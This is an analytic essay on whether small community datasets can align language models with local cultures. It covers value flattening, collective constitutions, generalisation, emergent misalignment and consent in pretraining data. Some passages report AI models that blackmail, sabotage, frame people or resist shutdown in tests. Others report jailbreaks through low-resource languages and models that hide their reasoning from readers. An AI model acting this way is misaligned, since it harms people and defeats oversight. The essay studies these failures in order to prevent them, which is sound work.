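Some of the flattening favored a minority answer. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents answered "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much". Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that the models gave a cautious answer close to most people's. But always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their similarity measure, so this suggestion doesn't explain why training led the models to answer "not very much".

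They suggest this happens because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use few independent directions in their internal space. Fine-tuning would then squeeze many cultures into a narrow space and drop the less prominent differences. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after tuning. In most settings, less than a tenth of the neurons in the original set were still in it after tuning, and for most models the newly active neurons numbered less than half of the original set. The researchers don't claim to have proved the cause. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that gives everyone the same answer might need fewer neurons.

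The 60–40 example suggests a simpler explanation. Age, sex and class predict a person's opinions only weakly, so the most common answer is often the best single guess for everyone. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a model that had learned the split perfectly would still have answered yes every time. Sampling answers according to the model's probabilities would show whether it had learned the minority view too. The untuned models also gave their most probable answers, which varied more but matched people's answers less well.

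The study covers only supervised fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions, so preference tuning on a community's own examples might have a different effect. But if a dataset contains only one approved answer per question, it excludes the minority's view before training starts. Dataset authors could avoid this by writing answers that describe the disagreement, such as "most families wait for the oldest host, but some let a guest begin".

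### Why the candidate answers must differ

Rating answers gives more people a say than writing them, but raters can only choose from what they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement. A religious rater might prefer a reply that mentions faith, but if both candidate replies are secular, their choice won't reveal that preference and preference tuning can't learn it.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four replies, three of which they had selected to express different values. The main analysis placed people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to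 self-expression.

The researchers had 21 leading models answer the same requests in English and placed them on the same scales. All 21 fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, in a region that covered only 41 percent of people. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because people chose from replies selected to differ, while the models wrote freely. Each person's position is also based on about 14 relevant choices, so some of the spread among people is due to chance.

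Drawing several replies from a model at random didn't help much. On average, 15 percent of sets of four contained a reply that leaned toward traditional values. Telling a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent, though the instruction didn't name any particular value. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

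When the researchers fine-tuned Llama models toward each of the four values using ordinary replies, a judge model preferred the tuned version to the original only about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even when the replies came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied replies, the tuned versions won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge also chose the preferred replies for training, so the experiment shows that varied replies made the values learnable but doesn't show whether people who hold those values liked the result.

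The team used this sampling method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. Despite the dataset's name, the annotators don't govern the data as a community. Meta ran the project, which hired them through a data-labeling platform. A small language project could borrow the sampling method, which takes one extra instruction. If the model doesn't know the local alternatives, speakers would have to write some of the replies themselves.

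### Giving unusual preferences more weight

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization is the method by which Oh and colleagues trained reward models mostly on the pairs where a country's raters disagreed with a general model, with less weight on the largest disagreements. In the basic version, the weight of a pair is:

$$W = \min\big(e^{\,r_+ - r_-},\,1\big)$$

Here $r_+$ is the general model's score for the answer the raters preferred, and $r_-$ is its score for the one they rejected. If the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher, the pair has a weight of 0.37. If the gap is three points, the weight drops to 0.05.

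The method improved average accuracy over ordinary training by only 0.6 points. The whole gain came from Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9 to 67.7 percent, while accuracy fell in four of the other six countries. Better settings raised the average gain to 1.3 points and improved accuracy in five countries, but the model then agreed with raters on only 29 percent of the disputed pairs, about the same as after ordinary training. With a larger reward model, the best version of the method beat ordinary training by less than 0.2 points.

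The ratings may also have little to do with culture. They come from PRISM, a dataset of English conversations, so Chileans and Mexicans were not judging answers in Spanish. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons that PRISM users gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent mentioned values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A disagreement between Chilean raters and the general model might therefore be about which answer was more useful.

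Oh and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture can hide its minorities. A Mapuche rater in Chile, for example, would count simply as Chilean. The weighting could make this worse, because the general model determines which opinions are treated as extreme, and these may include a small people's real customs.

Smaller groups are one alternative. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used survey answers from 2,012 Singaporeans to define 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. They found the most disagreement about religion and the least about social trust. When asked whether they worried about a war involving Singapore, women over 35 most often answered "very much", while men of every age most often answered "not much".

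The researchers fine-tuned seven small models to predict the most common answer in 50 of the groups, then tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose from 45 to 62 percent, above GPT-4.1's 57 percent. The test groups were new combinations of traits, such as Malays aged 35 to 44, but the questions were the same as in training. So a model could do well by repeating the answer it had learned for Malays in general, or even for all Singaporeans when the groups agreed. When the models wrote free-form answers, the improvement was small and often not statistically significant.

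Tan and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made the size of the models' errors more unequal between groups. This is true when the gap is measured relative to the worst group's error. But in their figures for groups defined by age and ethnicity, the absolute gap between the best and worst groups narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Predictions improved for every group, but Malays aged 55 to 64, who started with the second-lowest accuracy, gained less than average.

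Dividing people into smaller groups doesn't remove the 60–40 problem, because the model still learns only the most common answer in each group. The researchers warn that this may silence minorities within groups and encourage people to assume that group membership determines a person's views. They also needed at least 30 respondents per group, and a community of a few thousand could recruit that many for only a few broad groups.

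### A public that writes principles

Members of a group could instead agree on principles and have a model apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these choices largely replace human ratings in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), members of the public wrote the principles.

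"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, sex, income and region. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. In a small community, the same filter might exclude many elders. The participants knew that their rules would train a chatbot. They voted on one another's statements and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable ones.

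Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying the share of each group $g$ that was likely to agree with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, which a statement could reach if 85 percent of each group agreed with it. A statement with 90 percent agreement in one group but only 50 percent in the other would score 0.45 and fail, despite a clear majority overall.

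Either of the two large groups could block a statement, which partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule that also governs the people who disagreed. Smaller groups could not block one. Thirty people who all objected to a statement would make up less than 8 percent of even the smaller of the two voting groups.

The rule also left out some of the most important disagreements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Without either principle, the rest of the model's training will determine how it handles such conflicts.

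About half of the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. To compare the two sets, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles.

The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. Both models' answers were also closer to liberals' opinions than to conservatives', to about the same degree. The researchers didn't directly test how well either model followed its principles.

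Because everything else was the same, this is good evidence that changing a short list of principles can change a model. It doesn't show that public authorship caused the improvement, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles. The researchers also selected, merged and reworded the public's statements. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a critique of a similar OpenAI program, argues that such a process isn't really participatory if the developer has already decided what the model is for.

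A small community could write 95 short ideas, the number in the public's list, much more easily than thousands of examples. But the model that applies a principle must have learned what it means. "Choose the answer that shows proper respect to elders" would not help much if the model hadn't learned what those elders consider respectful. Training may also require outside help. Anthropic reports that the team probably couldn't have done it without the method's original developers.

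### Local elites and harmful norms

Critics can object that community control may give power to whoever already runs the community. Suppose a council chooses members of leading families to write a dataset, and they write that a widow should let her husband's brothers decide who farms her land. Many widows disagree, but nobody asks them. The model then gives this advice to every widow who consults it and presents it as the community's view. Before the model existed, a widow might have asked an aunt who thought otherwise. Oh and colleagues similarly warn that cultural training could entrench harmful content in the name of representation.

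One reply is that leaving the community out doesn't make the model neutral. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that without a deliberate local process, models will at best follow norms set by the leading AI companies, which are also a small elite. That is a good reason for communities to take part, but it doesn't show that the council would treat the widow better. She may be able to confront its members in person, but they can punish her for it.

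Beltoft and colleagues propose limits on what a local process can decide. Their example is a national model for Denmark, with principles that citizens keep revising. Commitments based on human rights would stay largely fixed, so a rule that denied widows equal treatment could be excluded from the start. Advocates of data sovereignty may ask who sets these limits, since outsiders have often claimed to know what is best for Indigenous peoples. The objection is weaker if the community sets the limits itself, but the council might then omit the one that protects widows.

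Under the proposal, the document would also mark a principle as contested if a dispute about values persists after informed discussion and divides identifiable groups. It would include the minority's version with equal standing, and the same people would draft both versions so that the minority's isn't badly written. A model could then tell the widow that people disagree, or refer her to a person. Anyone could also check whether the same group kept losing, which would suggest that an elite had captured the process. Marking disputes wouldn't help widows who are afraid to object openly, and the deliberating body would still decide which disputes count as contested.

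Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process on a computer and report that the principles stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith. But they assumed that 75 percent of the deliberating body acted in good faith. The simulation is therefore better evidence about hostile outsiders than about a captured council, which is the critics' main worry.

Dissenters could also make their own dataset. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes this argument about video game characters. In its example, bankers who dislike how other bankers portrayed the profession create their own version. If 80 good examples are enough to steer a model, a few dozen widows could do the same. If a model needs thousands of examples or a large archive, only groups with money and staff can make their own. Even a successful second model won't help a widow whose village school or clinic uses the council's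 version.

The remaining option is to give people outside the council real power over it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends paid community bodies that help decide how high-risk systems are tested and when they are good enough to release. It also recommends public reporting of harm and quick correction. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes what made community authority effective in Oakland, where residents had organized politically to win it. The law let the community refuse a proposal, an independent body held the institution to account, the institution had to justify its plans, and reviews took place every year. Those rules restrained a public institution, but a language community could apply them to its own council, with widows on the independent body and the council required to defend the advice about their land.

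## Whether values taught with small datasets carry over to new situations

No dataset can cover every situation its writers care about. A community that writes 200 examples about weddings and funerals will also want good advice about a quarrel over land. PALMS gave early evidence that values can carry over to new situations, since GPT-3 applied what it had learned from one answer about beauty to a question it hadn't seen. The easiest test of whether a value carries over is a new question about the same culture. A question about a different culture is harder, and the hardest test is general alignment, meaning whether a model is honest, avoids harm and accepts oversight in every situation.

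### New questions about the same culture

Arif and colleagues found that models can often identify a custom but don't recommend following it, and they tried to close that gap by fine-tuning. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries, about 90 per country. Each prompt described a situation and named the country but didn't state the norm. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand presents a project plan with several errors. The documented norm is to avoid direct criticism, so the right advice is to point out the errors indirectly.

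A large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the training answers using the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. The experiment therefore tests training on a small amount of data per culture, but not community authorship or consent.

The researchers then tested the models on 1,675 other scenarios from the same countries and 1,122 scenarios from eight countries left out of training. The table shows the percentage of open-ended answers that fit the documented norm, first for the trained countries and then for the left-out countries. "Plain" is the training just described, and "extended" also taught the models to correct false claims.

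| Model | Training | Country named | True norm also stated | False norm also stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.6 / 60.2 | 93.3 / 91.5 | 17.3 / 17.1 |
| Llama | Plain | 70.4 / 67.0 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 5.7 / 6.3 |
| Llama | Extended | 70.1 / 68.2 | 86.9 / 85.5 | 85.4 / 85.9 |
| Gemma | None | 63.9 / 62.5 | 93.5 / 93.8 | 16.8 / 15.7 |
| Gemma | Plain | 73.9 / 70.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
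| Gemma | Extended | 71.5 / 70.4 | 88.5 / 86.9 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| Qwen | None | 73.7 / 73.7 | 95.2 / 95.3 | 40.8 / 47.3 |
| Qwen | Plain | 78.2 / 77.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 15.3 / 18.3 |
| Qwen | Extended | 76.8 / 74.4 | 90.0 / 88.8 | 92.4 / 93.4 |

On new questions about the trained countries, plain training raised agreement with the norm by 11.8 points for Llama, 10.0 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen, so the models learned something they could use beyond the training scenarios. But no model reached 79 percent when the prompt gave only the country. Arif and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge of the norms still limits the models, as skeptics would expect.

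### Countries left out of training

In the eight countries the models hadn't trained on, plain training added 6.8 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma and 3.6 for Qwen. These gains were 58 to 80 percent as large as those in the trained countries.

A people that nobody has written examples about may therefore benefit from examples about others. The results are less encouraging for a community deciding whether to write its own, because countries with about 90 examples each in the training set gained only 0.9 to 5.0 points more than left-out countries gained from examples about other places. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different countries and the left-out ones may share customs with neighbors in the training set.

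The models can't have learned facts about the eight countries from training data that left them out. They may instead have learned to use the country's name. Before fine-tuning, when a prompt named no country, the models' advice fit the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut that gap to between 7 and 9 points. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the models' tendency to fit their advice to the country named, or it may only have taught them to state customs more clearly, which would also raise the judges' ratings.

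Every prompt in this test named the country, but people asking for advice about their own village rarely say where they are. A community that wants its norms to apply by default would need training examples and test questions that don't name it.

### Models that believe whatever the prompt claims

Plain training also made the models more easily misled by false statements in the prompt. When the prompt included a false norm, such as that Thais generally criticize each other directly, plain training lowered the share of correct answers from 17.3 to 5.7 percent for Llama and from 40.8 to 15.3 percent for Qwen. Arif and colleagues think the models learned to follow the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain training prompts contained no norms. Perhaps the training taught the models to present a local custom confidently, and they used the false one in the prompt.

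The extended version added prompts that stated values, true norms and false norms. When the norm was false, the training answer corrected it before giving advice. The share of correct answers to prompts with a false norm rose to between 85 and 93 percent, and it was just as high for countries left out of training. A habit of checking claims evidently carries over to new countries better than knowledge of particular customs.

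It also had drawbacks. When the prompt stated a true norm, the models followed it 5 to 7 points less often than they had before any fine-tuning. Qwen also lost nearly all of its improvement in the left-out countries when the prompt gave only the country, scoring 74.4 percent compared with 73.7 percent at the start. The models also became less likely to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scenario, such as a host who says that guests may ignore the usual custom.

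Training a model to resist false claims could do more harm to small communities. A model can check a claim only against what it has already learned, and its training data may not cover a custom of a few thousand people. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. A project that used this method would therefore need to include true customs the model has never encountered, so that it doesn't learn to treat unfamiliar ones as false. Nobody has tested whether that would work.

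### From good examples to good behavior elsewhere

Researchers working on general alignment have also found that some training improves only the cases it resembles. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude models fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

To reduce misbehavior, the researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

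These examples still resembled the test, and the improvement was partly an illusion. Training on such examples did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on this kind of data, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was broader.

The model did better in the audit when trained on the much smaller dataset of advice to people with ethical problems. In that dataset, the user faces the dilemma, for example while settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the model only gives advice. Giving advice is quite unlike a test in which the model can act by itself, so the improvement is better evidence that the model learned something general.

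Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, also carried over to new situations. It cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote such documents as questions and answers. Models trained on the rewritten versions recalled the facts less accurately and made up more. At least for teaching facts, a community might do better to explain its customs in essays and stories than to turn them all into questions and answers.

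These results suggest that a community should explain its reasons as well as its rules. An example about letting the oldest host speak first could include the reason, whether that is to honor age, to show who is responsible for the gathering, or to give guests time to listen. The model would then have some basis for advising a guest when the oldest host is absent. But the researchers taught a large company's ethical principles using millions of model-written tokens, and they didn't test whether a few dozen explanations of a local custom would have the same effect.

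They also propose that narrow training fails because the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining when it meets a situation the training didn't cover. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which supports this explanation. A model tuned on a community's wedding customs might likewise fall back on English-speaking countries' manners when someone asks about a land dispute.

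This kind of carry-over still seems to be the exception. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, published the update seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a few well-designed datasets can teach values that carry over even if most don't. But if a company with Anthropic's resources often fails at this, a community with a few hundred examples shouldn't assume it will succeed.

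Another study gives more reason for optimism about correcting specific faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

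A short training run can therefore make a model more honest when its designers aim for honesty and can measure it. The agents could repeatedly run public tests for each fault. A community usually has no such test for its norms, so it would have to write one and hide part of it from the designers.

### Whether cultural training makes a model less safe

A dataset that improves a model's handling of customs may leave its general alignment unchanged or make it worse. In *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models separately on data about safety, values or culture, then tested them on all three. They report trade-offs of 12 to 34 percent across the models they tested.

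That range is hard to interpret. The questions were all in English, and one language model helped write them and judged whether each answer was safe, ethical and culturally appropriate. No person checked the judgments. One measure also sometimes gives a model credit when its own answer breaks a norm. The study gives reason to test for trade-offs, but it doesn't reliably show how large they are.

There is better evidence that narrow training can do broad harm. For example, models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, and later studies produced it with other bad material, including risky financial advice.

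A community's dataset could make a model more misaligned even if the community never meant to teach it bad advice. Zhang and colleagues also built two datasets from chemistry questions that people had asked and answered online. One used the most upvoted answer to each question and the other used the most downvoted. The downvoted answers did more damage, but both datasets made models more misaligned on unrelated questions, so human authorship and the approval of other users weren't enough to prevent the effect.

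The upvoted answers may have done harm without teaching the model anything bad, because fine-tuning can overwrite a model's earlier safety training, just as it can make it forget facts. That would also fit the finding that LIMA's carefully chosen examples raised a Llama model's harm score.

Gentler training may not avoid the problem. In most cases, the more closely a model fit its narrow training data, the more misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules for the size of the updates during training on the financial advice, and none made the model much safer without making it learn the material less well.

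### Harmless-looking data with side effects

Some datasets change a model's behavior in ways that a careful reader of the data wouldn't expect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century. It also reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

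The bird names have a parallel in language projects, which often rely on old texts. A model trained on the colonial priests' Bible translations into Nheengatu might learn a colonial view of the speakers along with the grammar, and express it even in answers unrelated to religion. This is only a possibility, but a project could easily check for it.

To find more cases, Ye and colleagues had software search for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that looked ordinary but produced one of eight unwanted behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search found 6,575. It used a very small model, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other developers.

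Machine learning researchers then read 64 datasets and tried to predict their side effects. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time.

These numbers don't measure how often an ordinary community dataset would have a side effect, because the software searched for datasets with side effects and discarded the rest. A dataset could also qualify by raising the rate of a behavior only modestly. The study does show that 150 examples are enough to cause a side effect, and that reading all of them is a weak safeguard. People can also corrupt a dataset on purpose, so a project should record who contributed or changed each example.

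### Safety in low-resource languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 percent of the requests, GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of these languages. The figure doesn't describe today's models, but it shows that safety training doesn't automatically carry over from one language to another.

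For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues had native speakers write harmful requests in eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, and mark each one as harmful anywhere or harmful because of local history or culture. Fine-tuning on data based on these requests made a multilingual model safer with little loss of general ability.

Speakers add most in the local category. Suppose someone asks a model to write a rumor that a certain family has fouled the village well. An outsider might read it as gossip, while villagers know that the same rumor led to killings a generation ago. A translated English safety dataset wouldn't contain that request. But the eight languages all have millions of speakers, so the study is only indirect evidence for a language with a few thousand.

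Training a model in a community's language without safety examples could increase the risk of harmful answers. A model that can barely write a language can't give much harmful help in it. If the community's dataset makes the model fluent, its harmful answers will be easier to follow, and its English refusals may not carry over.

### Honesty and acceptance of oversight

Training on data from members of a group has improved models' general alignment in some ways related to avoiding harm. Training on native speakers' requests reduced harmful answers, and training on tweets about LGBTQ+ events reduced one measure of bias. There appears to be no published evidence that a community dataset has made a model more honest, or more willing to let people correct it or shut it down, but few studies of community data have tested for these effects.

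A dataset about greetings, gifts and funerals has no examples of a model admitting a mistake or accepting an order to stop, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on it to learn to do either.

Some local norms could make a model behave worse if it applied them too broadly. Indirect criticism is polite between colleagues in Thailand, but a model that learned to soften every criticism might fail to tell an engineer plainly that a bridge design is unsafe. A community may also reasonably teach a model not to tell outsiders a sacred story, but the project would need to check that the model doesn't also start refusing legitimate instructions from the people who run it.

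A community could write examples that draw these distinctions, such as one in which the model phrases a criticism politely but still lists every error. Work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests explaining why both politeness and honesty matter in that case.

### Testing a community dataset before use

A project should test the model with the same questions before and after training, because only the difference in its answers shows the dataset's effect. Some questions should come from members who didn't write the training examples, and some should cover situations that aren't in the dataset. The test should include true claims that the model is unlikely to have learned and false claims about the community's customs, some of them attributed to a source. When Arif and colleagues attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, untuned models gave correct advice only 5 to 7.5 percent of the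 time.

The project also needs questions unrelated to culture, including harmful requests, chances to lie and instructions to stop a task. It should ask them in both English and the community's language. Side effects can be uneven, so a few general questions may miss them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100.

Rare faults require many answers. If a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer among $n$ independent ones is:

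$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 1 percent of answers, a sample of 15 would miss it 86 percent of the time. A project would need 299 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, or 59 if it appears in 5 percent of answers. Members can't easily read hundreds of answers to every kind of question, so they might have another model screen the answers and then read the ones it flags. The screening model would also need to be checked, because it may understand the language poorly.

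Even a long test can miss faults that don't show in a model's answers. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what they write. Researchers can look for such problems in a model's internal activity, but only with access to its weights. This is a reason for a community to start from an open model.

If a test finds a side effect, the project should train the same model on a neutral dataset of the same size and format. A similar effect would suggest that fine-tuning itself had weakened the earlier safety training, and the project could try adding safety examples. If only the community's dataset had the effect, members could retrain without parts of it to find the cause.

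A leading language model could also read the dataset before training and predict what might go wrong. In the study by Ye and colleagues, one did this better than researchers did. But using a leading model would usually mean sending the dataset to the company that runs it. A community that built the dataset to keep control of its knowledge might prefer to run a weaker model on its own computers, even though that model would miss more problems.

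## Whether consent survives training and release

A community that wants to run its own model usually has to start from one that a company pretrained on other people's words or voices, mostly without asking them. The community's contributors may have agreed to every use of their own data, but their consent covers only the last stage of training. It may also give them little control if they later change their minds or a stranger copies the published data.

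### The isiXhosa model, layer by layer

Rajab and colleagues tuned a Meta speech model on isiXhosa recordings from paid speakers who had applied to take part. Rajab and colleagues don't quote a consent form or mention a right to withdraw, so it is unclear whether the speakers knew that their voices would help tune a Meta model.

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining MMS, the underlying model, on about 491,000 hours of audio from six collections.

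| Collection | Hours | Content |
|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli | 371,000 | European Parliament events |
| New Testament recordings | 55,000 | Scripture read aloud in 1,362 languages |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 50,000 | Books read aloud in eight European languages |
| Common Voice | 8,800 | Sentences read by volunteers |
| VoxLingua-107 | 5,300 | YouTube audio |
| BABEL | 1,000 | Telephone conversations |

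(The paper prints 8.8 hours for Common Voice, but the total only adds up with 8,800.)

The word "scraped" describes only part of this audio. Three-quarters of it comes from events at a public institution. Common Voice volunteers, who supplied less than 2 percent of the hours, agreed to terms that allow any use. The people in the YouTube videos probably don't know that they helped train a speech model.

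The New Testament recordings matter most for small languages, because religious recordings are among the only speech data available for many of them (*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, 2026). According to *MaSS* (2019), which describes one of the websites Meta used, only native speakers make the recordings, and the community is consulted about adding background music. So the speakers took part willingly, but for a religious purpose. Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians wouldn't consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. That conclusion is about the text, and a speaker could agree with it and still want a say in how Meta uses the recording.

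The speakers have little control over the result. Rajab and colleagues put the tuned models online for public use, and the dataset's makers remain its stewards. The models also depend on MMS, which Meta released for non-commercial use only, so a Johannesburg startup exempt from the isiXhosa dataset's license fee would still need a different base model to sell a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that "sovereign" AI bought from outside companies can hide a continuing dependence on them. The dependence here is milder because anyone can download MMS for free, but it still limits what the community can do.

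Whether the tuned model counts as consented depends on whose consent matters. The isiXhosa recordings are consented data, but the model as a whole isn't consented, because it learned from about 63,000 hours of other audio for every hour of isiXhosa used in tuning, and few of the other speakers had agreed to train a model. The team had a good reason to build on MMS, since ten hours is far too little to train a model from scratch. Te Hiku Media's first Māori model used nearly 400 hours and still got about one word in four wrong. That need for more data doesn't make up for the missing consent, however. It would be more accurate to state what the contributors to each set of training data agreed to than to call the whole model "consented".

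### Pretraining on permitted data

Another option is to replace the lower layer, the pretraining data. Asking and paying everyone whose writing is used is unrealistic at that scale. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the writers of pretraining data even low wages would cost billions of dollars. Two large projects have settled for weaker forms of permission.

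Kandpal and colleagues accept an open license as permission to train. Their Common Pile contains text that is in the public domain or that its owners let anyone use, change and share for any purpose. It includes research papers, old books, government documents and computer code, and leaves out anything licensed only for non-commercial use. They acknowledge that someone who chose an open license may never have considered language models. Many of these licenses also require credit, and nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the people whose work influenced it.

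Apertus, a Swiss family of models, was trained on web text without requiring explicit consent from the sites. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, started with scraped text and removed sites that had opted out through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should leave alone. They checked this file in January 2025 for the million largest English sites in their data and the million largest in other languages, then applied the results to text scraped as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. They kept the text of sites that had no such file or had gone offline.

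| | Common Pile | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as permission | Open license or public domain | No opt-out found in January 2025 |
| Size | About 8 terabytes from 30 sources | 15 trillion tokens used in training |
| Languages | Mainly English | 1,811 |
| Copyrighted text whose owner did nothing | Left out | Used |

Honoring opt-outs is better than ignoring them, but it works poorly for small communities. A village website may be too small to be on the list of sites checked for opt-outs, and its owner may never have heard of robots.txt. Whoever runs the site controls that file, so a speaker who posts stories on a large forum has no way to opt out.

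The stricter standard also covers fewer languages. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out non-English text before training their models, so those models are a poor base for isiXhosa. A community can choose a base model with clearer permission for its training data or one trained on some text in the community's language, but neither project offers both.

Even the Common Pile depends indirectly on scraped data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models because it is unclear who may license it. But they transcribed 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube video with Whisper, which OpenAI trained on audio from the web.

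Models trained on permitted text do fairly well against others of similar size and amount of training. Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text in more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code and academic knowledge. It did worse on two tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby sites carry open licenses. Those sites might also describe how people treat each other, although a second version of Comma did well on a test about social situations.

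The harder problem is running out of text. For the second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both versions on most tests. Smaller models need less text. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the Common Pile, outperformed other open models of its size.

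On general language tests, Apertus came close to models trained without its restrictions. The 8-billion-weight version averaged 65.8 percent, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the 70-billion-weight version averaged 67.5, compared with 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Qwen2.5 72B. It was weaker on academic knowledge, where the large version scored 65.2 percent and OLMo 2, a model less than half its size, scored 71.9. The models differ in many other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of honoring opt-outs.

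Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page now offers version 1.5, which adds reasoning and image input.

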